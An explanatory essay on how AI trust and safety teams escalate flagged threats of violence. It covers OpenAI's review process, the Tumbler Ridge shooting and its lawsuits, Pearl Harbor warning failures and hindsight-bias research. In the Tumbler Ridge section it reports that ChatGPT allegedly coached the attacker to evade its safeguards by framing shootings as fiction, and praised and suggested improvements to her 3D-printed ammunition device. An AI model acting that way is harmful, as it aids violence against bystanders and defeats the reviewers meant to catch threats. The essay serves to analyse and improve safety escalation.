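# Lessons from Intelligence Warning Failures for Escalation in AI Trust and Safety Teams

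## How a flagged conversation moves through an AI company

Companies that run AI chatbots employ trust and safety teams to detect, review and act on harmful use of their products. Their work includes reading conversations in which a user seems to be planning violence. A reviewer who believes the danger is real then has to persuade someone more senior to act, for example by telling the police.

Intelligence agencies have faced this problem for decades. An analyst sees signs of an attack and reports them to a superior, who weighs them against other concerns, and sometimes the attack comes anyway. Inquiries into Pearl Harbor in 1941, the Yom Kippur War of 1973 and the attacks of 11 September 2001 reconstructed in detail who had known what, and when. Such a case is called a warning failure, meaning a harmful surprise that occurs because the organisation did not act adequately on evidence that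 someone in it held.

In February 2026, a ChatGPT user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had flagged and banned her account in June 2025 but had not referred her to police, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on 28 April, describes how the company handles flagged conversations. The post is the best public guide to the process, but it doesn't reliably show what staff did in June 2025, because OpenAI wrote it after the shooting and says it keeps revising its review steps and criteria.

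### From flag to referral

Colin, a hypothetical user, spends nine evenings telling ChatGPT about the supervisor who fired him from his warehouse job. At first he wants help with a letter of complaint. By the sixth evening he is asking when the night shift changes over. On the ninth he asks about buying a rifle and says that all of this is for a short story.

The chatbot's training takes effect before any monitoring. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, but to answer neutral questions about it. Colin may therefore get a refusal on one message and help with his letter on the next. OpenAI's description does not include refusals as a trigger for human review.

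Before a person looks at the conversation, something has to flag it, or mark it for review. Software does this at scale. OpenAI lists classifiers (programs trained to sort text into categories), reasoning models (language models that work through a problem in steps before answering), hash-matching (comparing a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files) and blocklists. *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (OpenAI, 2025) names two outside tools, both for detecting child sexual abuse material: a classifier called Safer from the American non-profit Thorn, and blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. Child-protection groups have large collections of known images to match against, but nobody has a list of all the ways a man might write about his supervisor, so detecting threats of violence depends mostly on software that estimates what the words mean.

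The software can draw on both what a user writes and the account's activity. If Colin's messages score below OpenAI's cut-off, the case ends without any employee reading them. The April post doesn't include the cut-offs or the error rates. Colin's case is hard to catch because each message is fairly ordinary on its own. OpenAI acknowledges that some risks appear only as a pattern within a long conversation or across several, and says it has improved ChatGPT's ability to recognise such patterns.

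Constantin reported in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (2026) that OpenAI had announced a newer measure in October: ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically, without a human reviewer stepping in first, when a user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone. After several such endings, the company may temporarily pause the account.

If the software does flag Colin, his conversation goes to a frontline reviewer, the first trained person to read and judge flagged material. This reviewer can see the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time. OpenAI limits reviewers' access to user information and has them work inside secure systems under confidentiality rules. Those limits protect the great majority of users, who are planning no harm, but they also mean that the reviewer has to judge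 Colin almost entirely by what he typed. A relative or a police officer could find out in an afternoon whether he owns a gun, has threatened the supervisor in person or really does write short stories.

The reviewer has two separate matters to settle: whether Colin broke the usage policies, and whether he may actually hurt someone. The answers can come apart. A bored teenager may break the rules with a gruesome request and be no danger to anybody, while a dangerous man may keep his questions within the rules. OpenAI's post describes several possible outcomes at this point:

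- The reviewer dismisses the flag as harmless, or gives it low priority, in which case it may wait a long time.
- The company bans the account, tries to close the user's other accounts and takes steps to stop new ones.
- The reviewer escalates the case, meaning that it passes to someone with more expertise or authority.

A company can ban a user and also escalate the case, but a ban alone deals only with the breach of policy. It removes Colin from ChatGPT but leaves him as angry with his supervisor as before, and the company can no longer see what he writes unless it spots a new account. Because a ban feels decisive, it is also easy to stop there without escalating.

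A reviewer who was too harsh may learn of the mistake, because a banned user can appeal and OpenAI says it reviews those appeals. Nobody appeals a dismissal, so if the reviewer believes the short story and closes the flag, the company is likely to learn of the error only if Colin attacks someone and an investigator later finds his account.

OpenAI escalates a limited subset of cases, those showing signs of potentially serious real-world harm, to what it calls a more in-depth investigation. Investigators assess the overall level of risk using structured criteria, which generally means a fixed set of factors that everyone applies, so that the result depends less on who reviews the case. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The post does not include the criteria or name the unit that does this work, though the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs refer to an Intelligence and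 Investigations team, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

If the investigators or their superiors conclude that the risk is too low, the case stops, perhaps with a ban. Otherwise the company makes a referral, which means it reports the user to police or another outside authority on its own initiative. OpenAI's stated test is an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, and it says a user need not have spelled out a target, means and time. The post says "we notify law enforcement" but doesn't identify who applies the test, even by job title. An earlier OpenAI post, *Helping people when they need it most*, says the reviewing team may ban users. An outsider can therefore tell who may close Colin's account, but not who may decline to call the police about him.

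The company may also contact people other than the police. Constantin reported that since July 2026, parents who have linked their account to a teenager's get an alert if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence. In April, OpenAI said it would soon let users name a trusted contact to be notified when they may need support. For an adult like Colin, such a notification would depend on his having named someone.

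*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes what followed one referral in Brazil, drawing on a press report that OpenAI had linked to. OpenAI passed information about a 36-year-old farmer to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Police arrested him on the accusation that he had spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody before his release in August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If the lawyer is right about the missing replies, the police had less context than an OpenAI reviewer would have had. The public facts don't establish whether the referral saved the child's life or put a man in jail over words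 he would never have acted on.

Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, thinks police should decide whether a threat is credible, not the company, SFist reported in *ChatGPT has now been used in two high profile violent attacks* (2026). There is a good argument for this, because police can visit people at home and often have information the company lacks. In Tumbler Ridge, they had already visited the user's home and temporarily removed guns from it. But no police force could read everything that OpenAI's software flags, and most users would not want it to, so somebody at the company still has to choose which cases to send. Marple's position is best read as an argument for sending more cases on weaker evidence, which would reduce users' privacy and take up more police time.

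### How many cases, and who reads them

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or between two and three a day if the true number is close to 200. The company released the figure on 30 October. Rijo listed what it left out: the countries and agencies involved, the kinds of threat, the number of arrests or charges, any earlier quarter for comparison, and the number of users or conversations behind the referrals. OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots and cited two news stories as support, one about the Brazilian case and one about a cyberstalking case in Florida, but these don't show how the other referrals turned out. Without knowing how many cases reviewers considered and turned down, an outsider cannot tell whether 200 is far too few or far too many. A Community Safety Report planned for early 2027 may fill some of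 the gaps.

Reports of child exploitation are far more numerous. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives a figure of 126,597 for January to June 2026, or about 700 a day. These reports go to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States. The page has no figure for violence referrals, but it does list government requests to OpenAI for user data in the same six months: 620 for non-content data, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests.

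The law accounts for much of the roughly three-hundredfold difference between reports of child exploitation and reports of planned violence on ChatGPT, so the difference doesn't show how much more common child exploitation is there. Under a US federal statute, a company that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service must report it, and faces fines if it knowingly fails to. The company doesn't have to search for such material or decide whether the user is about to hurt anyone. In 2024 Congress extended the duty to cover child sex trafficking and the enticement of minors, but not planned violence in general.

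In June 2025, no federal statute required an AI company to report a user like Colin. The Stored Communications Act allows, but does not require, a provider to give the authorities a customer's messages when it believes in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury. European law is stricter. Under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, a hosting service must promptly inform the authorities when it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is unsettled how far that rule applies to private conversations with a chatbot. In its April 2026 account, OpenAI describes using its own criteria to decide when to refer users for violence and mentions no legal duty to do so.

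Flagged conversations seem to have few human reviewers. OpenAI says "a small team" reviews users who are planning to harm others. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up. Neither source gives a headcount or the number of cases per reviewer, so outsiders cannot calculate the workload. Some hypothetical figures show why it could easily become unmanageable.

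Suppose a service has ten million users, 100 of whom intend to attack someone. The base rate, meaning the share of all cases examined that are real threats, is one in 100,000. The company has very good software, which flags 90 of those 100 people and wrongly flags only one in a thousand of the other users, or about 10,000 people. Reviewers therefore receive about 10,090 flagged users, fewer than one in a hundred of whom are dangerous. Reading each user's conversations once, at ten minutes per user, takes almost 1,700 hours, a month's work for ten or eleven people. Ten minutes is also a short time to review a case like Colin's, which covers nine evenings of conversation.

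A reviewer can make two kinds of error. Acting on a threat that was not real is a false alarm, and failing to act on a real one is a miss. In the example, the software has missed ten dangerous users before a reviewer reads anything. A reviewer who then dismissed every flag would be right more than 99 per cent of the time but would miss the other 90 dangerous users.

### Three ways to fail

After an attack, people tend to ask why the company did not know. That question often conflates three failures that need different fixes.

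Sometimes nobody collected the evidence. The Khaleej Times reported in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that OpenAI's investigators were at one time looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and, because the law required it, child exploitation. They were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, and the company did not see how widespread disturbing conversations had become. This was not strictly a warning failure, since no one at the company had noticed anything to warn about. It is relevant because companies and agencies often blame a lack of evidence when the real reason is more embarrassing.

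In other cases the organisation has the evidence but does not understand it. For example, a reviewer opens Colin's conversation from the queue, sees the remark about a short story and moves on. Or one reviewer reads the sixth evening and another reads the ninth, and neither sees both. More data would not have helped, but more time per case, better training, or a system that put the nine evenings on one screen might have.

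In the remaining kind of failure, someone understands the evidence but the organisation still does not act on it. A reviewer reads all nine evenings, concludes that Colin means it and recommends calling the police, but someone with the authority to decide says no. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege a failure of this sort at OpenAI. Fixing it means changing how the company makes decisions: who may overrule a reviewer, on what grounds, whether the reviewer can take the case to anyone else, and what gets written down.

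Misdiagnosing a failure can make matters worse. A company that blames missing evidence will probably scan more conversations and lower the threshold for flags. If its reviewers had understood the case but failed to persuade senior staff, more flags won't fix that problem, and the same small team will have less time to review each one.

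## The Tumbler Ridge decision at OpenAI

OpenAI has confirmed in outline what it did about the Tumbler Ridge attacker but has disclosed little about how it decided. Its fullest statement is a letter of 26 February 2026 from its vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. A few days earlier, the *Wall Street Journal* had reported an argument among staff, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, as heise online's *Rampage in Canada* noted. The most damaging details come from people suing OpenAI and have not been tested in court.

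### From the flag to the ban

The *Journal* reported that Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025. OpenAI's software flagged the account, and the company passed it to human reviewers. According to O'Leary, they had to determine whether the user had broken the usage policies and whether the account warranted a referral to police. The reviewers therefore did not have to think of involving the police themselves.

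The plaintiffs say more about the flag than O'Leary, who mentioned only a violation of the usage policy. Lawyers for Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom Van Rootselaar gravely injured, give its label as "gun violence activity and planning", Michigan Public (2026) reported. The later complaints described in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026) give it as "gun violence activity and attack planning". Even if the plaintiffs have the wording right, the label is weaker evidence than it seems, because a classifier applies the same label to everything that resembles the category, including thriller plots, and the reviewers had to work out what they were looking at.

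About a dozen employees discussed what to do, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarised the *Journal*'s report. Some read the messages as a warning of real violence and urged senior management to contact the Canadian police, but management decided against it. Other accounts differ on who made the decision. Mother Jones (2026) attributed it to company leaders, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*, wrote that the staff themselves debated the matter and decided not to alert the police. The failure would be different in each case, because either management rejected the concerns of worried employees or the employees persuaded one another not to make a referral.

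OpenAI says the case fell short of its referral threshold, the written standard a case must meet before the company goes to the police. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the threshold was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary wrote that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning". These are different tests, because a teenager who writes every night about shooting people may be a serious risk without having planned anything. A reviewer looking for a plan could truthfully report that there wasn't one. OpenAI has not made clear which wording its staff used in June.

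The company also worried more generally about referring too many people. It told the *Globe and Mail* that a young person could be distressed if officers turned up unannounced, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. That page is an advertisement for clients by Edelson, the plaintiffs' law firm, which repeated the remark to criticise it. The concern is still valid, since a looser test would send police to the homes of many people who meant nothing by what they typed.

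OpenAI banned the account that month and did not contact the police.

### The second account

Van Rootselaar kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who come back, O'Leary wrote, but the company found her second account only after her name became public in February. It then gave the details to police.

In a motion filed on 7 December, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused her prompts more than 1,800 times and urged her to seek professional help more than 500 times (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*, 2026, drawing on a TechCrunch report). The company also told the court that she disliked updates it had made in autumn 2025. She wrote that she would use another AI model, and her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 per cent.

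OpenAI cites these figures as evidence that its safeguards worked. They also show that she was still talking to ChatGPT months after the ban, so she must have been using another account. Bot Mutiny's report does not break down the refusals by account. If even a few hundred came after June, a simple count of refusals per user would probably have singled her out, but OpenAI has not listed refusals as a trigger for review.

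Two *Mother Jones* articles describe a less cautious chatbot. In September, the magazine reported that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on how to get round its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). In November, citing unnamed sources, it reported that the chatbot had called an ammunition device she had 3D-printed "super cute" and later suggested improvements. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively from her conversations. If the September article is right, ChatGPT taught her a way to hide her intent that would also work on a human reviewer, though it isn't clear whether she learned it before or after OpenAI's staff read her messages.

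### The attack and what OpenAI disclosed

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

OpenAI met British Columbia officials the next day. The officials say the company did not mention the June flag at that meeting and did not ask for a contact at the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) until 12 February (Particle.news, *OpenAI Flagged Tumbler Ridge Suspect in 2025*). The RCMP has confirmed that OpenAI contacted it after the attack (MCAC, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026).

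The *Journal*'s story appeared about nine days later, and Canadian ministers called the company to a meeting. O'Leary's letter followed within two days. She conceded that under its revised criteria OpenAI "would refer the account banned in June 2025 to law enforcement" if it came across the account now. Any company would have found it hard to say otherwise sixteen days after the attack. Still, if O'Leary was right, the messages that staff read in June were alarming enough to justify calling the police, and staff didn't call because of OpenAI's standard or the way someone applied it.

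In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published a letter in the local newspaper, *Tumbler RidgeLines*. "I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement," he wrote (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary "and yet grossly insufficient". In the passages the press quoted, Altman did not explain who made the decision or whether they followed the company's rules.

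### Who decided

The people who sued in April blamed OpenAI's leadership in general terms. Thirty more plaintiffs sued on 2 September with more specific allegations. According to OPB, they say the company's Intelligence and Investigations team found that the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP. They allege that the global affairs team then overruled the investigators. That team, led by the veteran political strategist Chris Lehane, handles public relations, public policy and political relationships.

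One of the complaints comes from Deidre Rushlow, who teaches seventh grade at the school. Her lawyers wrote that the decision was made "by Lehane himself, or by someone in his chain of command", and that Altman ratified it. They made the allegation "on information and belief", which lawyers use for something a plaintiff believes but cannot vouch for first-hand. The "or" suggests that in September the plaintiffs did not know who had said no. The plaintiffs have not named Lehane as a defendant.

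Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original referral decision or that the investigators report to Lehane. Kwon said that they and the legal department report to him, and denied that political or public relations factors played any part. In another part of his statement, quoted in CFJC Today's *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (2026), he said that automated systems leave the hardest calls to human judgment, but "within standards to minimize discretion", and that this judgment "is not infallible".

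A reporting line doesn't show who has the final say, because investigators could answer to Kwon while another executive approved referrals, which is roughly what the plaintiffs allege. Kwon's flat denial that Lehane took part is more relevant. But in the statement as the press quoted it, Kwon did not name the person who decided or deny that some staff wanted to call the police.

Each side has something to gain from its version. The plaintiffs want punitive damages, which, if California law governs the cases, they can generally get from a company only when an officer, director or managing agent committed, authorised or ratified the wrongdoing. A middle manager's mistake would therefore be worth much less to them. OpenAI would look far worse if a public relations executive had overruled its threat investigators than if trained people had misjudged a difficult case.

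The two accounts may be compatible, because OpenAI's test required a threat to be both credible and imminent. The investigators could have found this one credible, as the plaintiffs allege, while whoever applied the test concluded that it wasn't imminent, as the company maintains. The sentence OPB quoted from the allegations contains nothing about timing. But John Rice, the plaintiffs' lead Canadian lawyer, says staff had identified a credible threat of *imminent* gun violence. An internal memo from June 2025 could show whether he is right.

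The evidence so far makes it fairly safe to believe that some employees wanted to tell the police. Sources told the *Journal* that they did, and OpenAI has acknowledged that it considered a referral. The claim that Lehane's team stopped them is much weaker, because it rests on an allegation that the plaintiffs hedged and a named executive has denied.

### The lawsuits

The parents of a critically wounded girl filed the first civil suit on 9 March, according to Fortune's *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026). Seven more suits followed in federal court in San Francisco on 29 April. Those plaintiffs accuse OpenAI and Altman of failing to notify the police and of aiding and abetting the attack. They also argue that GPT-4o, the model Van Rootselaar used, played a crucial part in it. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs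 suing OpenAI* reported that the September filings brought the total in that court to 37. Eby blamed the company for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

OpenAI first argued that any legal action should take place in British Columbia rather than California, Proctor (2026) reported on 17 September in *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. Four days later, the province itself sued in San Francisco. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to share the attacker's chat history, according to Weichel (2026) in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*.

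The province wants a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. It also wants its recovery costs, including the cost of rebuilding the school, which is to be demolished. Its lawyers allege that safety staff recommended contacting police and that company leaders did not act. They cite whistleblowers and the *Journal*'s reporting (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). The whistleblowers may turn out to be important, but the rest repeats the *Journal*'s reporting, so the complaint should not count as fully independent confirmation of it.

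In the first significant ruling, on 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep the chat logs entirely sealed. She ordered the plaintiffs to publicly file their amended complaints on 8 December, along with their briefs opposing OpenAI's argument that the cases belong in British Columbia. She allowed narrow redactions for weapons instructions and references to third parties, and left the question of whether to unseal the complete logs for further argument. OpenAI had cited the RCMP's continuing criminal investigation, but Corley noted that the RCMP had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it.

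Corley also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. If it doesn't, OpenAI would not have needed the Act's emergency exception to alert the police in 2025.

Sharma (2026) described what OpenAI's systems caught as "explicit, flagged threats", whereas the company says it saw no credible and imminent planning. The logs could settle this disagreement, since readers of the June messages will be able to judge which description fits. The logs won't include what employees said to one another. For that, the plaintiffs need OpenAI's internal documents about the decision, which they have requested.

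In its motion of 7 December, OpenAI argued that it had no legal duty to alert the police. It told the court that a psychotherapist has a special duty to warn when a patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person, but that a chatbot maker does not. California's courts established the therapist's duty in the 1970s, in the Tarasoff case. No federal statute required a report, so the plaintiffs need a judge to recognise a comparable duty here. A judge ruling on such a motion generally assumes that the plaintiffs' facts are true and decides only whether they amount to a legal wrong. OpenAI could therefore win without anyone establishing who made the decision in June 2025.

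### Where the warning could have been lost

The public evidence is strong for some stages of the case and almost absent for others:

1. Detection worked in June 2025. OpenAI and the plaintiffs agree that the software flagged the account.
2. The first human review probably did not lose the warning either, since the case reached about a dozen people. Nobody outside the company knows whether they all read the full conversations or whether some saw only a summary.
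3. The concern may have weakened on its way up. There is no public evidence about this in either direction, because OpenAI has not released any memo, message or note of a meeting.
4. The referral threshold stopped the case, by OpenAI's own account. This is the best-supported explanation, and O'Leary's concession that the company would now refer the account strengthens it.
5. A senior person may have overruled the investigators. The *Journal*'s sources support a version of this in which management turned down worried staff. Only the plaintiffs say that the global affairs team did it, and OpenAI denies that.
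6. The company may have missed a chance to reopen the case. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in experts to refine its criteria "several months ago", which would be before the attack. She did not mention anyone applying the new criteria to users it had already banned.
7. The ban failed to keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT, and OpenAI did not detect the second account. The company has confirmed both.
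8. A referral might have been slow to reach the right officers. OpenAI reportedly had to ask the province for an RCMP contact after the attack, and O'Leary promised direct contacts with Canadian police two weeks later. Both facts suggest that the company had no well-used route in 2025, though they don't prove it.

A warning from OpenAI would have reached a police force that had already visited the home and temporarily removed guns from it. Nothing on the public record suggests that OpenAI's staff knew this when they assessed the messages. The Decoder reported that Van Rootselaar had also allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall on the gaming platform Roblox. OpenAI, Roblox and the police each held part of this information, and there is no sign that anyone combined it before the attack.

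No one knows whether a referral would have prevented the killings. Rice calls them predictable and preventable, which is understandable, because an officer who knew about the guns might have taken the June messages far more seriously than someone in San Francisco who had only the text. But police might also have gone to the house, found no grounds to detain anyone or seize anything, and closed the file almost eight months before the attack.

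## Why real warnings are hard to tell from noise

The staff who read Van Rootselaar's messages in June 2025 did not know what she would do the following February, but everyone who reads them now does. This difference in knowledge distorts many arguments about missed warnings. *Pearl Harbor* (1962), by the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, is the classic study of the problem.

On 7 December 1941, Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, and killed about 2,400 people. American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages for more than a year. Wohlstetter wanted to know how a government with that advantage failed to see the attack coming.

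Her answer was that officials had plenty of signals, meaning evidence that points to the coming event, but far more noise, meaning irrelevant or misleading evidence. History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* recounts that other intelligence suggested Japan might strike Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines. American planners also struggled to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win. Much of the noise was accurate and counted as noise only because it pointed somewhere other than Hawaii.

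### Four warnings in 1941

On 24 September, Japan's foreign minister, Toyoda (1941), asked the consulate in Honolulu to divide the waters of Pearl Harbor into five areas and report on the warships in each. He wanted to know which were at wharves and buoys and, if possible, when two or more lay alongside the same wharf. The US Army finished translating the message on 9 October. In hindsight, it looks like preparation for a bombing raid. A pilot would want to know about ships moored side by side, because a torpedo can't reach the inner one.

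In October there were more ordinary explanations. Toyoda told the consulate he had "no objections to your abbreviating as much as you like", which suggests the ministry wanted shorter telegrams. Many of the decoded messages concerned consuls spying on the location of ships, according to *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946), a memo from the Central Intelligence Group, the CIA's predecessor. Japan had already shown interest in this harbour in February, when Okuda (1941) reported from the Honolulu consulate that six battleships, 35 destroyers and 36 submarines were there, and identified the battleships by type. The same information would have helped a saboteur, a submarine captain or a staff officer working out how fast the fleet could put to sea.

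But the grid was new, and a careful analyst would at least have asked whether any other port had been given one. *Dorn Report on Kimmel and Short* (Dorn, 1995), a review for the Defense Department, noted that Washington did not pass the request on to Admiral Husband Kimmel and General Walter Short, the commanders in Hawaii. On 18 November Toyoda's successor, Togo (1941), asked about ships in several more areas, including "Manila Bay Honolulu". The translation is dated 5 December, two days before the attack, and includes a guess, in a footnote, that he meant Mamala Bay, off Honolulu.

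Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the US Navy, sent a much blunter message on 27 November. "This dispatch is to be considered a war warning," he told the commanders of the Pacific and Asiatic fleets. He expected an aggressive Japanese move within days. The Hewitt Inquiry's *The War Warning of November 27th* reproduces the text. Stark named the probable targets as the Philippines, the Kra Peninsula (the strip of land joining Thailand to Malaya) or possibly Borneo, and did not mention Hawaii.

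Stark's list was a good forecast, since Japan invaded all three places within weeks. His staff had seen troops and ships moving south, and his deputy, Admiral Ingersoll, testified that the landing craft were a kind Japan could use only in the Far East. Three days earlier, with less evidence, Stark had warned of a "surprise aggressive movement" of any type. Better evidence about the southern invasions therefore made the warning less useful to Hawaii. Admiral Turner, who drafted the warning, said he had expected some kind of attack on Hawaii but left it off the list because he did not expect a landing there.

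Kimmel and Short discussed the message and concluded that the attack would come in the western Pacific. According to Dorn, they also seem to have relied on Washington to warn them in time if Hawaii came under threat. Short's own orders were to carry out reconnaissance without alarming civilians, and he prepared for sabotage. His men parked their planes close together in the open, where guards could watch them easily, but this also made the planes easier for Japanese pilots to bomb.

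The next warning came on the morning of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Just after seven, two privates at a radar station on the north coast of Oahu saw a large formation of aircraft about 130 miles away. They phoned the information centre, where Lieutenant Kermit Tyler told them not to worry about it. Tyler had reason to believe that American B-17 bombers were due from California, and the formation was approaching from roughly the right direction. The bombers did arrive, during the attack. Radar in 1941 could not show whose aircraft it had detected, so the formation could also have come from an American carrier.

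In Washington that same morning, officials read a decoded instruction to Japan's ambassador to deliver a diplomatic note at exactly 1 p.m., an odd time for a Sunday. That was 7:30 a.m. in Hawaii, soon after sunrise, but it was also 2 a.m. in Manila and 1:30 a.m. in Malaya. Washington expected landings in that region, and those hours would let troops land in the dark. The deadline could also have had a purely diplomatic reason. At about noon, General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, sent the Pacific an alert that said, "Just what significance the hour set may have we do not know."

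The army's radio link to Hawaii was down, so signals staff sent Marshall's alert by commercial telegraph. It reached Honolulu at 7:33, about twenty minutes before the first bombs fell, and went on by messenger. Short didn't get it until that afternoon. Noise had delayed the decision to send the alert, but the delay after that was due to slow delivery.

Wohlstetter's explanation has a weak point. According to a U.S. Navy history, Japan's diplomatic messages became much more hostile after 26 November but did not include where its fleet was going. That information was only in naval messages that the Americans had not yet read. So the surprise was partly a failure to obtain evidence, and even a perfect reader of the decoded messages would have had to infer the attack on Hawaii from hints.

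One of those hints was a drop in Japanese naval radio traffic, which Turner testified was heavy in early November and then almost stopped between the 20th and the 25th. The silence convinced him that the fleet had put to sea, but it didn't show where the fleet was heading, and on earlier occasions carriers that fell silent had turned out to be in home waters. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016) built a Bayesian model of the episode, which revises the probability of each possible attack as evidence arrives. They concluded that the silence carried considerable information and that officials misread it at the time.

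The officers knew that an air raid on Pearl Harbor was possible. In January 1941 a letter from the navy secretary had put one at the top of a list of dangers to the base. The Army Pearl Harbor Board, which investigated during the war, quoted the letter in *Critical Period* and found a "startling" contrast between what many of those responsible had written about an air attack beforehand and what they wrote afterwards. But by late November the officers had fresh and accurate evidence of an invasion thousands of miles away.

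### What an outcome does to the evidence

Wohlstetter wrote that after an attack a signal is "always crystal clear". The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested whether knowing an outcome changes how people read the evidence that came before it (*Hindsight ≠ foresight*, 2003, a reprint of his 1975 paper). He later wrote in *Judgment and Decision Making* that Wohlstetter's book had strongly influenced the work.

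Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The passage left out the outcome. Fischhoff randomly divided the students into five groups. One group was told nothing about the outcome. The other four each read an extra sentence that presented a different outcome as true, so three of them read a false one. The outcomes were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement and a stalemate without one. All the students then estimated, from the passage, how probable each outcome had been.

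In Fischhoff's study of the conflict between the British and the Gurkhas, students who didn't know the result gave the British a 34 per cent chance of winning and the Gurkhas 21 per cent. Students who had read that the British won put the British chance at 57 per cent, and those who had read that the Gurkhas won put the Gurkhas' chance at 38 per cent. Fischhoff ran six such comparisons using four events. For all 24 reported outcomes, students who had read that the outcome happened rated it as more probable, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Reading that an outcome had happened raised its estimated odds by a larger factor when it had seemed less likely, which matters here because attacks are very unlikely beforehand.

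The result also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale, students who thought the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.78, against 4.28 for those who didn't know and 4.11 for those who thought the Gurkhas had won. Similarly, a reader who knows about the bombing picks the grid request out of hundreds of messages about ships.

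In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students the result but asked them to answer as they would have if they hadn't known it. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high on average, hardly better than when nobody had asked them to ignore it. In a third, 94 students guessed how other students, who did not know the result, had answered. Those who knew the result guessed 8.7 points higher than those who didn't. An investigator who asks what a reviewer should have seen is attempting much the same task as the students in the third experiment.

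Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, a 2021 study of 890 people, found a moderate effect of 0.6 standard deviations. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (2025), tested 431 people in Brazil and found an effect of only 0.12 when it pooled all the comparisons. The strength of the effect in Fischhoff's set-up is therefore uncertain. But researchers have found hindsight bias in many other settings, including medicine and the courts, according to the retrospective *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025).

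The medical evidence is closer to the work of a trust and safety team, because it concerns professionals who judge other people's decisions. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee doctors in the Netherlands marked diagnostic decisions out of ten, with five counting as a fail. Each case had two versions, identical except for a last sentence saying whether the patient did well or badly. The average mark was 6.26 when the patient did well and 5.25 when they did badly.

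Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, found a smaller effect in 212 people who read about hospital accidents. On a five-point scale, participants rated the staff's responsibility at 2.99 when the patient came to little or no harm and 3.25 when the patient died, although the staff's actions were identical. Among participants with expertise in patient safety, 15 per cent recommended some form of punishment after the mild outcome and 24 per cent after the death. Expertise reduced the bias overall but did not remove it. But participants rated the accidents as highly avoidable whatever happened to the patient.

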